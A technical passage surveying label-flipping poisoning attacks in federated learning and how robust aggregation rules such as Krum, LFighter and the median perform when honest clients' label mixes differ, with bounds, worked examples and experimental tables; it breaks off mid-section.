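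*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the paper that introduced Krum, lists "biases in local datasets" among the causes of failure, alongside software bugs and attackers. The paper covers distributed training in general, where an operator can often divide the data evenly. In federated learning, biased local datasets are the normal case, and a rule that excludes them is working as its designers intended.

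Even a perfect aggregation rule would depend on how much honest clients differ. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule $F$ by its worst-case error relative to the honest spread:

$$\kappa^\star=\sup\;\frac{\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n)-\bar\Delta_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert\Delta_i-\bar\Delta_S\rVert^2}$$

Here $S$ is any group of $n-f$ updates that might be the honest ones, $\bar\Delta_S$ is their average, and the supremum runs over all possible updates and all such groups. They show that no rule can bring $\kappa^\star$ below $f/(n-2f)$. For 8 malicious clients out of 20 this is 2, so every rule has cases in which its squared error is at least twice the honest clients' mean squared distance from their own average. For Multi-Krum with $m=12$, their upper bound on $\kappa^\star$ comes to about 17.

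An example with one parameter shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 12 clients send 0 and 8 send 1. If the 12 are honest and the 8 are attackers, the right answer is 0, and a robust rule has to return it because the honest clients agree exactly. But the same 20 numbers could come from 4 honest clients that send 0, 8 honest clients with unusual data that send 1, and 8 attackers that send 0. The honest average is then 0.67, but the rule still returns 0 because the server can't tell the two cases apart. The rule's squared error in the second case is 0.44, twice the honest variance of 0.22.

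FoolsGold assumes the opposite, that honest clients differ and malicious ones resemble each other, so some skew in the data might help it. Jebreel and colleagues found that it did on MNIST. With IID data, FoolsGold penalized the honest clients for being alike, and the attack success rate rose to nearly 100%. It did better with skewed data (α = 1). On CIFAR-10, whose photographs vary more than MNIST's digits, FoolsGold worked well with IID data and much worse at α = 1. The similarity of honest updates evidently depends on the images as well as on the label mix.

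### The trace in the output layer

The assumption that poisoned updates look different from honest ones is more plausible if the server compares only part of each update. Relabelling foxes as dogs has a predictable effect on the fox and dog rows of the last layer, so a flip that is invisible among 11 million parameters might be obvious there. Two older defences use this idea.

Tolpegin and colleagues proposed the earlier detector in 2020. The server picks a suspected source class. For every update, it takes the difference between the client's parameters and the shared model's, and keeps only the values for weights that feed that class's score. It collects these pieces over many rounds and rescales the values for each weight to have mean 0 and variance 1. It then applies *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction in which the pieces vary most, then the direction of greatest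 variation at right angles to the first. The server plots every piece along these two directions. If it doesn't know which class to suspect, it repeats the procedure for each class.

The method works because an honest client's update raises the model's fox score on pictures of foxes, while an attacker's update lowers it. When honest clients hold similar data, most of the differences between their updates are random and spread over many directions. The attackers' updates all differ from the honest ones in the same direction, which principal component analysis is good at finding. But honest clients with many or few foxes also differ along roughly this direction, so the method may work less well under label skew, when the mix of labels varies between clients.

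On CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the plots showed separate groups of honest and malicious updates even when only one of the 50 clients (2%) was malicious. A single client could form a group because the plots pooled updates across rounds. With five clients taking part in each round, 190 rounds give about 950 points, of which roughly 19 should come from the attacker. The groups stayed apart over all those rounds, although the model was changing.

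All these experiments used IID data, and at most 20% of the clients were malicious. The procedure also ends with a plot, so someone has to decide where to divide the two groups. Tolpegin and colleagues report no detection or false-positive rates for the procedure.

LFighter, which Jebreel and colleagues published in 2022, turns the idea into an automatic filter. It works as follows when clients have similar or moderately skewed data:

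1. For each class, the server measures the length of the gradient for that class's row of the output layer and adds up the lengths over all clients. It takes the two classes with the largest totals as the likely source and target.
2. It extracts the gradients of those two rows from every client's update and divides the clients into two clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.
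3. For each client in a cluster, it finds the largest angle to any other member, and it averages these angles. It multiplies the average by the cluster's share of all clients.
4. It excludes the cluster with the lower score and averages the remaining updates.

LFighter gives a low score to a cluster that is small, tight or both. Jebreel and colleagues expect attackers to form the tighter cluster because they share a goal. LFighter's k-means step always returns two clusters, so LFighter excludes some clients even when all are honest.

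The signal in these two rows becomes clearer during training, because attackers and honest clients agree about everything else. Suppose 30% of clients relabel all their foxes as dogs. A model that has fitted the resulting mixture gives a picture of a fox a probability of about 0.7 for fox and 0.3 for dog. These are the residuals, in the order fox, dog, cat, at the start of training and at that later stage:

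| Picture | Client | Residual at the start | Residual later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | Honest | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | (−0.3, 0.3, 0) |
| Fox | Malicious | (0.33, −0.67, 0.33) | (0.7, −0.7, 0) |
| Cat | Either | (0.33, 0.33, −0.67) | close to (0, 0, 0) |

The residuals of an honest and a malicious client on a fox differ by (−1, 1, 0) at both stages, so the signal grows in absolute terms only if the features do. It does grow relative to everything else, because the residuals on cats disappear. Those on foxes can't, since no model can fit both the honest and the flipped label. At the start, random differences in how many cats each client holds can hide the attack, but later they contribute almost nothing to the updates.

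Measurements by Jebreel and colleagues fit this account. When they compared one client's updates with and without flipped labels, the gradients for the two affected classes were 115° apart. The gradients for the other eight classes were only 18° apart and had similar lengths (55 and 66).

LFighter has a separate procedure for the extreme case in which each client holds a single class. The server chooses the number of clusters from the data, and if two clusters have their largest gradients in the same class, it excludes the smaller one. In the experiment where attackers relabelled sevens as ones, their updates were very close to those of honest clients holding ones, but this method separated them without excluding any honest client. The updates therefore still contained evidence of the attack. However, the method requires fewer attackers than honest clients with the target class, and the server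 must know how the data are skewed across clients to choose the right procedure. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that the server identify the skew by plotting the gradients, asking the clients which classes they hold, or inferring the classes from the signs of the gradients.

Both defences are now dated, and later papers use LFighter mainly as a baseline. The central idea of both defences, that label flipping is easiest to see in the output layer, has held up better than the methods.

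### Detection with similar and skewed data

Rahman and colleagues compared several of these rules while testing a defence of their own that relies on accuracy reports from clients. In every run, 40% of the clients swapped all their labels in pairs. CIFAR-10 had 20 clients and a network of 11.2 million parameters, and MNIST had 100 clients and a network of 21,800. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate, both for the last round of training and averaged over three runs:

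| Rule | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, α = 1 | MNIST, IID | MNIST, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 100% / 17% | 75% / 33% | 100% / 3% | 100% / 3% |
| FLAME | 100% / 8% | 42% / 17% | 100% / 11% | 100% / 14% |
| LFighter | 100% / 0% | 46% / 8% | 100% / 0% | 85% / 0% |

Outlier detection can catch label flipping: with IID data, all three rules caught every attacker on both datasets. With moderate skew, however, FLAME and LFighter missed more than half of the attackers on CIFAR-10.

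Multi-Krum seems to have performed best, but its figures match a rule that drops exactly ten of the 20 clients every time. With IID data, those ten were the 8 attackers and 2 honest clients, which gives the false-positive rate of 17%. At α = 1, they were on average 6 attackers and 4 honest clients. Dropping ten clients at random would catch half of the attackers, so catching 75% is a much weaker result than it looks. FLAME and LFighter excluded only about five clients per run at α = 1. LFighter still caught 46% of the attackers, which shows that it could still partly distinguish them from honest clients.

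Accuracy on CIFAR-10 followed the detection rate. With IID data, Multi-Krum reached 72.9%, FLAME 71.1% and LFighter 73.2%, compared with 42.1% for plain averaging. At α = 1, the three defenses reached 60.8%, 56.9% and 59.0%, compared with 44.2% for plain averaging. Accuracy varied widely between these runs, with standard deviations of 15.8 points for Multi-Krum and 13.3 for LFighter. Each detection rate at this skew is also based on only 24 attackers across three runs.

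The result for the coordinate-wise median, which excludes no clients, fell less sharply, from 62.9% with IID data to 57.9% at α = 1. It had less room to fall, because with IID data it was about ten points behind the rules that removed all the attackers. At α = 1 it did about as well as those rules, and its results varied less, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

On MNIST, the same degree of skew hardly mattered. Multi-Krum, FLAME and LFighter all reached at least 98.5% accuracy, and the median reached 97.6%, while plain averaging stayed near 50%. LFighter missed 15% of the attackers but lost almost no accuracy. The digits are easier to classify, the network is about 500 times smaller and there are five times as many clients. Rahman and colleagues didn't vary these separately, so we can't tell from their results which one made detection easier. The smaller network is a plausible explanation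 for Multi-Krum and FLAME, which compare whole updates or models, but less so for LFighter, which uses only the output layer.

The LFighter result at α = 1 seems to contradict Jebreel and colleagues, who reported that their method stayed robust on CIFAR-10 at the same level of skew. Both experiments used the same type of network, 20 clients and nearly identical training settings, but Jebreel and colleagues relabelled only dogs as cats, while the other experiment swapped all ten labels in pairs. LFighter looks for one source and one target class, so it examines at most two of the ten rows affected by the swap. It still caught every attacker when the data were IID, but with skewed data it had less evidence to distinguish attackers from honest clients, whose updates also differed from one another. The choice of dogs and cats may also have helped LFighter in Jebreel and colleagues' experiment.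 Tolpegin and colleagues found that an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model already mistook 200 of 1,000 dogs for cats, so these two classes may have large gradients even without an attack.

Multi-Krum shows the opposite pattern. It caught every client that flipped all its labels in Rahman and colleagues' IID experiments, but did badly in Jebreel and colleagues' IID experiments, where attackers flipped the labels of only one class in ten. With 40% of clients malicious, the standard deviation of accuracy on that class during training was 1.25 times its mean, compared with 0.26 times under plain averaging, so accuracy was less stable with the defence than without it. One possible reason is that the attackers' updates were more alike than the honest ones, which would give them low Krum scores and lead Multi-Krum to keep them. A full flip changes enough of an 11-million-parameter update for Multi-Krum to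 detect it, while flipping one class barely changes the update. LFighter is built for single-class flips, so a server operator who doesn't know which attack to expect has no obvious way to choose between it and Multi-Krum.

A weaker version of the full attack was also harder to detect. When attackers at α = 1 flipped a random quarter of their labels, LFighter excluded only 17% of the attackers and 14% of the honest clients, which is hardly better than excluding clients at random.

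*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) tested Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME on data with more skew (α = 0.5) and a flip from one class to another. When 25% of the 50 clients were malicious and joined after five clean rounds, source-class accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was between 81% and 89%, depending on the rule. On the network-traffic dataset CIC-Darknet2020, it was below 1% with all four rules. On a second traffic dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it was between 53% and 60%, while the F1 score, an overall measure of classification quality, stayed above 0.95. All these runs used skewed data, so they can't show how much of the damage came from the skew and how much from the datasets.

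## When honest clients differ more than poisoned ones

A hypothetical training round can isolate the effect of label skew by leaving out every other difference between clients. Seven clients each hold the same number of pictures, in different mixes of foxes, dogs and cats. The untrained model gives each class a probability of one third. The server compares only the last layer's bias terms, one for each class.

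A client's gradient for each label's constant is 1/3 minus the share of its examples with that label. The distance between two clients' gradients therefore equals the distance between their label shares.

Client 7 is malicious. Its pictures are 40% foxes, 30% dogs and 30% cats, and it relabels half of its foxes as dogs. Its labels are now 20% fox, 50% dog and 30% cat, which is exactly the mix that client 2 has honestly. With $n=7$ and $f=1$, each Krum score adds up the squared distances to the four nearest clients:

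| Client | Fox | Dog | Cat | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1.22 |
| 7 (malicious) | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.26 |

If Multi-Krum averages the six lowest-scoring updates, it keeps the attacker's update and rejects the one from client 6, which holds a third of the honest clients' cat examples. FABA, a rule that repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average, would also remove client 6's update. If all seven clients had started with equal shares of the three classes, the same flip would have given the attacker a score of 0.22 and every honest client a score of 0.

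The rejection also makes the result worse than if the server had done nothing. The honest clients' average mix is 30% fox, 30% dog and 40% cat. Each rule's result corresponds to a mix of its own:

| Rule | Fox | Dog | Cat | Distance from honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28.6% | 32.9% | 38.6% | 0.035 |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | 28% | 34% | 34% | 0.075 |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.10 |
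| Multi-Krum or FABA | 31.7% | 36.7% | 31.7% | 0.11 |

The median and the trimmed mean treat each class separately, so their shares don't add up to 100%. Krum itself keeps a single update and would have to break a tie between clients 4 and 5. Client 5 has exactly the average mix, while client 4's mix is 0.24 away from it.

The numbers in this example were chosen to illustrate the problem, but experiments show it too. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained models on MNIST with 20 clients and no attackers. They made each digit rarer than the one before it and gave the clients different data. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. With IID data, all three reached at least 97.7%. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models trained with Krum and the median had learned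 only the two or three most common digits. Centred clipping, which doesn't discard any client's update, matched plain averaging.

They also designed an attack called *mimic*, in which every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. No rule can filter out the copies without also filtering out the original. When 5 of 25 clients did this on non-IID data, accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. A mimic has to see another client's update, whereas client 7 produces an update that is just as hard to filter out by relabelling some foxes.

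Bao and He (2022) explain in *BOBA* that if clients differ only in their label shares, an honest client's expected gradient is an average of the class gradients, weighted by its shares. With three classes, all such gradients lie in a triangle with one corner per class. A rule that picks the densest part of the triangle favours some classes over others, which Bao and He call selection bias. For the constants in the invented round, a label flipper's expected gradient also stays in the triangle, because false labels still form a valid set of shares.

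In network security, a client may resemble client 6 because it is one of the few that have seen a rare kind of intrusion. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses the term *geometric indistinguishability* for the overlap between such clients' updates and malicious ones. The overlap grows when clients add random noise to their gradients to protect privacy. The paper offers the idea as a way of thinking about failures, and it applies to malicious updates in general, not only those from flipped labels.

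### What the weights still reveal

Clients 2 and 7 send identical constants, but their weights differ because their "dogs" are different animals. An illustrative calculation gives the size of the difference. Suppose the model gives every input the same probabilities $p$, and let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ be the average feature vectors of the source and target classes. The attacker relabels a share $q$ of its examples. Compare it with an honest client that has the same labels, and assume that the flipped examples are typical of their true class. The two clients' gradients then differ only in the contribution from that share:

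$$q\,(p-e_t)\,\mu_s^\top-q\,(p-e_t)\,\mu_t^\top=q\,(p-e_t)(\mu_s-\mu_t)^\top$$

The length of this matrix, and so the gap between the two clients, is

$$q\,\lVert\mu_t-\mu_s\rVert\,\lVert e_t-p\rVert$$

The middle factor makes similar classes harder to separate. In the invented round, $q$ is 0.2 and $\lVert e_t-p\rVert$ is 0.82. If the average fox and the average dog have feature vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, the gap is 0.07. If the vectors were at right angles, the gap would be 0.23. Even the most similar honest clients in the table, such as 1 and 4, differ by 0.14 in their constants, before the server compares any weights.

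This fits a result from Jebreel and colleagues' experiment. When attackers relabelled sevens as ones, two digits that people also confuse, the malicious updates closely resembled the honest updates.

Equal predictions for every input are realistic only at the start of training. Later, the flipped foxes have larger residuals, which can make the gap much wider than the formula gives.

A wide gap still doesn't identify the attacker, because the server also needs to know what an honest client with those labels would have sent. In principle, it could work this out. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) shows that with enough local data, a client's gradient is approximately the sum of the class gradients, each multiplied by the client's share of that class. On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, the gradients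 of the three species pointed in clearly different directions. A client that relabels foxes as dogs adds the gradient of a fox labelled "dog", which no mix of honest classes contains. A server that only compares clients with one another doesn't check for that gradient.

### How far a poisoned client can pull the average

If robust rules can do worse than plain averaging, how much harm does plain averaging let through? For label poisoning, Peng and colleagues give an answer in terms of two distances from the honest clients' average gradient $\nabla f$:

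$$\xi=\max_{k\ \text{honest}}\lVert\nabla f_k-\nabla f\rVert,\qquad A=\max_{k\ \text{poisoned}}\lVert\nabla\tilde f_k-\nabla f\rVert$$

Here $\xi$ bounds how much honest clients differ, and $A$ bounds how far poisoned clients stray, for any model parameters. Let $\delta$ be the poisoned share of the clients. The average gradient over all clients then differs from the honest average by $\delta$ times the difference between the poisoned and honest averages, so the error is at most $\delta A$.

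A robust aggregator's error depends on $\xi$ instead. Peng and colleagues call a rule $\rho$-robust if the distance between its result and the honest average is never more than $\rho$ times the largest distance between an honest update and that average. A smaller $\rho$ is better, but no rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when fewer than a third of the clients are poisoned, or below 1 when a third or more are.

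They then prove that, by the end of training, the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient, which would be zero at a perfect solution, settles at order $\rho^2\xi^2$ with a robust rule and at order $\delta^2A^2$ with the plain average. The proofs cover smooth neural-network losses and clients that train on random samples of their data.

With large IID datasets, honest clients' gradients are nearly the same, so $\xi$ is close to zero while $A$ isn't, and robust rules have the better guarantee. Extreme label skew removes that advantage because $\xi$ grows to the same order as $A$. If each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, an honest client with only dogs deviates from the average about as much as a malicious one with only foxes labelled as dogs.

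Peng and colleagues prove this for a model that consists of only a last layer and has non-negative inputs, such as pixel values. Let $M$ be the length of the longest average input vector of any client, and suppose that this length is similar for honest and poisoned clients. With $K$ classes and $R$ honest clients,

$$A\le 2\sqrt K\,M,\qquad \xi\ge\left(1-\tfrac1R\right)\left(1-\tfrac1K\right)M$$

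For ten classes and nine honest clients, $A$ is at most $6.3M$ and $\xi$ is at least $0.8M$. $A$ could therefore be about eight times as large as $\xi$ and still count as "the same order". In the experiments, the two were much closer.

Once $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, the guarantees can be written in terms of $\xi$ alone. The last two columns give the factor in front of $\xi^2$ for two shares of poisoned clients:

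| Rule | Order of the remaining error | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lower bound for any rule | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows how each rule's guarantee weakens as the share of poisoned clients grows, but not which rule is best at a given share. For the trimmed mean, the omitted factor can grow with the number of honest clients. When 10% of clients are poisoned, three of the four rules have guarantees of similar size. At 30%, FABA's guarantee is almost worthless, while the plain average's guarantee still matches the lower bound.

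### A limit for every rule

The lower bound applies to any method whose result doesn't depend on which clients are honest. This includes every practical method of combining updates, since a server that knew who was honest would drop the others. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove a similar bound, again using messages that are consistent with two different sets of honest clients.

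In a small version, ten clients each hold one number, and the model is a single parameter that should equal the honest clients' average. Nine clients hold 0 and one holds 3. At most one client is poisoned, which leaves two possibilities that matter:

- The client with the 3 is poisoned. The right answer is 0.
- One of the clients with a 0 is poisoned. The honest clients hold eight zeros and a 3, so the right answer is 1/3.

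Any value the server returns is off by at least 1/6 in one of the two cases. The plain average is 0.3, which is off by 0.3 in the first case and by 0.03 in the second. A rule that ignores the outlier returns 0, which is correct in the first case and off by 0.33 in the second. Their worst-case errors are therefore about the same.

If the poisoned client holds 300 instead of 3, the plain average jumps to 30, while the robust rule still returns 0. Ignoring the 300 is safe if the server's operator knows that honest clients never differ that much.

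These two versions of the example explain why the papers seem to disagree. Farhadkhani and colleagues ask whether defending against clients that can send anything is excessive when the real threat is poisoned data. They conclude that it isn't, because a robust method achieves the best possible order of error under either threat. But their model lets a poisoned client replace its whole dataset with anything, including the 300. Peng and colleagues let it change only the labels. Because the inputs stay the same and the loss limits the effect of a false label, $A$ is finite. With extreme skew, $A$ is also no larger in order than the honest spread, as with an attacker that can hold a 3 but not a 300.

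Both results can therefore be true. Robust rules are the right protection against arbitrary poisoned data, but they can be unnecessary or harmful against flipped labels when clients differ strongly. The decision to use them in a real system depends on whether an attacker would only change labels, which a server can't verify.

The formulas also look different. The bound in Farhadkhani and colleagues is of order $\frac fn\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$, where $\zeta^2$ is the honest clients' average squared deviation and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. Peng and colleagues square the poisoned share, $\delta$, but multiply it by the squared *largest* deviation, $\xi^2$. When one honest client is far from the rest, the largest deviation is much greater than the average, which offsets the smaller factor $\delta^2$. In the example with the 3, $\delta\zeta^2$ is 0.09 and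 $\delta^2\xi^2$ is 0.07.

"Optimal" here refers only to the order of the error. When one of ten clients is poisoned, the guarantee Farhadkhani and colleagues prove for their method, momentum followed by a trimmed mean, is about 140 times their lower bound. Bounds this far apart can't predict which rule will do better in a particular system. The guarantee also requires a loss whose slope always grows with its height above the minimum, which neural networks don't generally satisfy.

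Both papers study attackers who want to make the model worse overall, and neither gives a bound on the damage to any single class. An aggregation error that is small by these measures could still mostly affect the fox class, while the honest clients' average loss would barely change.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also compare a few fully poisoned clients with the same amount of bad data spread evenly over everyone. If a share $b/m$ of each honest client's examples is corrupt as well, the error has the order

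$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}+\frac bm\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradients of single examples vary within a client. When clients differ more from one another than examples do within a client, concentrating the bad data in a few clients does more harm. Skew thus helps an attacker who controls whole clients, but it makes little difference to the harm from scattered labelling mistakes.

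### Ten clients, one of them poisoned

Peng and colleagues tested their theory with ten clients, one of which flipped all its labels. It replaced each label $b$ with $9-b$ in one version of the attack, and with the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability in the other. They compared the plain average with the trimmed mean, FABA, centred clipping and LFighter, the filter that clusters output-layer gradients.

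They split the data in three ways: IID, a Dirichlet split with α = 1, and one class per client. The outcomes, with both attacks taken together, were:

| Model and data | IID | α = 1 | One class per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, MNIST | All do well, but the plain average is clearly the worst | FABA and LFighter best | All suffer, plain average best |
| Small network, MNIST | All close to training without an attack | All close to training without an attack | All suffer, plain average best |
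| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | All close, except clipping under the second attack | Plain average, FABA and LFighter best | All suffer, plain average best, trimmed mean fails |

The first row closely matches the theory. With IID data, honest clients send nearly the same updates, so removing the attacker brings some benefit with almost no loss. Outlier detection still helps at α = 1. The plain average does better than outlier detection only when each client holds a single class.

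The attack did less damage to the networks in the other two rows when the data were IID. This may be because only about a tenth of the labels were false, and a flexible model can fit that mixture and still rank the true class first. These results are hard to compare with those of Rahman and colleagues, who found large losses under plain averaging on CIFAR-10 with IID data, because they had 40% of clients flip their labels, four times the share used here.

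The one-class split puts defences that exclude clients at a severe disadvantage. There are ten classes and ten clients, so the poisoned client holds every training example of its class. A perfect detector would remove that client and leave the model with nine classes, which limits accuracy to about 90%. This explains part of the accuracy gap between every aggregation rule and training without an attack. Each honest client is also the only source of its class, so wrongly excluding one can lower accuracy by another ten points. Plain averaging avoids this second loss because it excludes no clients.

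The poisoned client isn't easy to find either. After it relabels all its 3s as 6s, it has the same labels as the honest client that holds the 6s, just as client 7 had the same labels as client 2. In this split, the measured values of $A$ and $\xi$ were close together for all three models under both attacks.

Peng and colleagues also varied the skew and the attack together, training the small MNIST network with α between 5 and 0.01 while the poisoned client flipped each label with a probability between 0 and 1. At α = 0.01, the plain average beat every robust rule at every flip probability. At α = 0.03, it still did, except when the client flipped all its labels. Robust rules overtook the plain average as the clients' data became more alike or the attack stronger.

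Peng and colleagues recommend the plain average when clients' data differ enough, or when poisoned labels disturb updates about as much as honest updates differ from one another. Lower values of α mean more skew, and at values such as 0.03 clients have little data outside one or two classes. Much of the evidence that detectors fail comes from milder skew, with α at 0.5 or 1. At that level of skew, Rahman and colleagues found that even imperfect filters beat plain averaging by more than ten points on CIFAR-10. So across a broad middle range of skew, outlier detection misses many attackers but is still better than no defence.

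### Replies in 2025 and 2026

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the argument to networks without a server, in which each client averages its model with those of its neighbours. The error of a robust rule then depends on the share of poisoned clients nearby. Under extreme skew, the best robust rules of a certain type leave an error of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest poisoned share in any honest client's neighbourhood. A suitably weighted average leaves an error of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, where $\delta$ is the poisoned share in the whole network.

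In one test network, a single poisoned client among ten made up a third of one neighbourhood. The weighted average was the most accurate rule in that network when data were strongly skewed, but robust rules such as IOS, which discards outliers one at a time, beat it when data were IID. A central server has only one neighbourhood, so the poisoned share of that neighbourhood equals the poisoned share of the whole network, and the best robust rules have guarantees of the same order as the average's. The advantage of plain averaging under a server therefore comes from constant factors and from how fast the guarantees worsen as $\delta$ grows.

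Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) reply to Farhadkhani and colleagues in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*. They accept that poisoned data and arbitrary updates equally harm the model's fit to the honest clients' training examples, but show that the two threats differ in how they affect the model's ability to *generalize* to examples it hasn't seen. They measure this through *stability*, which is how much the model's loss can change when one honest client replaces one training example.

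With convex losses and a robust rule called SMEA, poisoned data adds instability in proportion to $f/(n-f)$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. Clients that can send anything add at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once they make up a third of the total. For 7 malicious clients out of 15, the two expressions are 0.88 and 2.6. The reason is much the same as in Peng and colleagues. A client that can send anything can watch the others and react, whereas a poisoned client must fix its dataset before training and can send only gradients of an ordinary loss on that data.

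Boudou and colleagues also found a drawback that plain averaging avoids. SMEA averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best, and a tiny change can alter which updates it selects. Suppose three clients train one parameter and have gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99. With $f=1$, SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and gets about 0.5. If the first client then replaces one of its 50 examples and its gradient becomes −0.02, the closest pair is −0.02 and −1. Their average is about −0.5, so changing one example at one client has reversed the direction of training. The plain average of all three gradients moves only from −0.003 to −0.01.

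Label skew creates these conditions, with honest clients far apart and no natural cluster to select. The proof shows that SMEA can't avoid this instability in the worst case, and whether another robust rule can avoid it is an open question. Boudou and colleagues still don't recommend plain averaging, arguing that it has no guarantee when clients misbehave. That is true if poisoned data can be arbitrary, but false if only labels can change.

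### Making honest clients look alike

If skew hides the attacker, a server could try to reduce that skew before looking for outliers. Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing*, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and passes the group averages to a rule such as Krum or the median. Client 6's update would then always be averaged with updates from other clients, and its group would change each round.

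Averaging updates in groups of $s$ reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of $s$. But one attacker poisons its whole group, so the poisoned share can rise by the same factor. With 8 malicious clients out of 20 and groups of two, up to eight of the ten groups could contain an attacker. Krum's guarantee holds only if less than a quarter of the groups are poisoned. If one client in seven is malicious, even groups of two could raise the poisoned share to two in seven, which is over that limit, so the guarantee doesn't allow any grouping.

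*Nearest-neighbour mixing* instead replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that such steps help the standard rules handle skewed data but add computation and can lower the share of attackers that the rules tolerate. Erbani and colleagues likewise found that the benefit drops sharply when many clients are malicious.

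BOBA works directly with the triangle of class gradients. The server finds the flat surface that best fits most of the updates and projects every update onto it. It then uses a few labelled examples of its own to locate the corners, estimates each client's label shares and drops clients whose shares are clearly impossible, such as strongly negative ones. This keeps client 6, whose mix is unusual but possible. It would probably keep client 7 too, because if foxes and dogs have similar features, a fox labelled "dog" produces a gradient near the dog corner and the client's shares look ordinary. Bao and He accept some error of this kind as inevitable, because malicious clients that behave like honest ones can always shift the average label mix in proportion to their number.

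Erbani and colleagues change the training itself with WoLA, a method in which each client weights its examples so that its classes count as if every client had the same label mix. The server announces that mix before training starts, but may have to estimate it from clients' reports. Malicious clients can lie in these reports, though Erbani and colleagues argue that this has limited influence.

In the invented round, weighting to a common mix of one third each makes all seven clients' constants identical, including the attacker's, so only the difference in the weights remains. Two fifths of the examples the attacker labels "dog" are foxes, and that label now counts for a third of its gradient, so the effective flipped share falls from 0.2 to 0.13. The gap shrinks to $0.11\lVert\mu_t-\mu_s\rVert$, but honest clients now differ only by chance, so an outlier detector could pick out the attacker.

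Chance matters more after the weighting, though. Client 6's few foxes each now count more than three times as much as before, so its gradient depends heavily on which foxes it happens to have. A client without any foxes can't give them a weight.

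## When flipped labels damage the shared model

A poisoned update that goes undetected may still leave the shared model's predictions unchanged. Perifanis and Pavlidis trained their sketch recogniser with FedAvg and no defence while five of the ten clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. After 50 rounds, the model mistook 3 of 500 test circles for donuts, the same number as without an attack.

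### How much of the class the attackers relabel

In the same experiment, three malicious clients did more harm than five:

| Malicious clients | Their share of all training data | Share of circles relabelled | Attack success rate | Global accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
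| 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Perifanis and Pavlidis chose the malicious clients at random for each run, and the groups of three and five had only one client in common. Based on the counts, the other two clients in the group of three held at least 45% of all the circles.

With IID data, 30% of the clients hold about 30% of every class, so the proportion of malicious clients is a good estimate of how much of a class they can relabel. With label skew it is not, because a few clients can hold most of a rare class and half of the federation may hold very little of it.

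Perifanis and Pavlidis explain their results through the *pooled loss*, the loss on all clients' data combined. FedAvg approximately minimises this loss when clients train only the last layer. Suppose the attackers relabel a share $r$ of the source class, and the model can't tell the relabelled examples from the others. The average loss on the source class is then

$$-(1-r)\log p_s-r\log p_t$$

which is lowest when $p_s=1-r$ and $p_t=r$. The model predicts whichever class is more probable, so its prediction should switch from the source class to the target class once $r$ passes one half.

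This fits most of the table. Relabelling 2.2% or 21.4% of the circles had no measurable effect, and relabelling all of them switched almost every prediction. The run with 64.3% relabelled fits less well, because every circle should eventually have switched but only 12.6% did. The attack success rate was still rising, but only from 11.8% to 12.6% over the last ten rounds. The starting model already recognised circles, and 403 of the 500 test circles came from its training data. The clients' circles were difficult for this model, so relabelling them may have had less effect on ordinary circles. Each result also comes from a single run, and no run had between 21.4% and 64.3% of the circles relabelled, so the experiment doesn't show where the switch begins.

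### Damage below one half

When clients train a whole network, a class can collapse even though most of its labels are correct. Tolpegin and colleagues used IID data, so the share of dogs relabelled as cats was about the same as the share of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy on dogs fell as follows:

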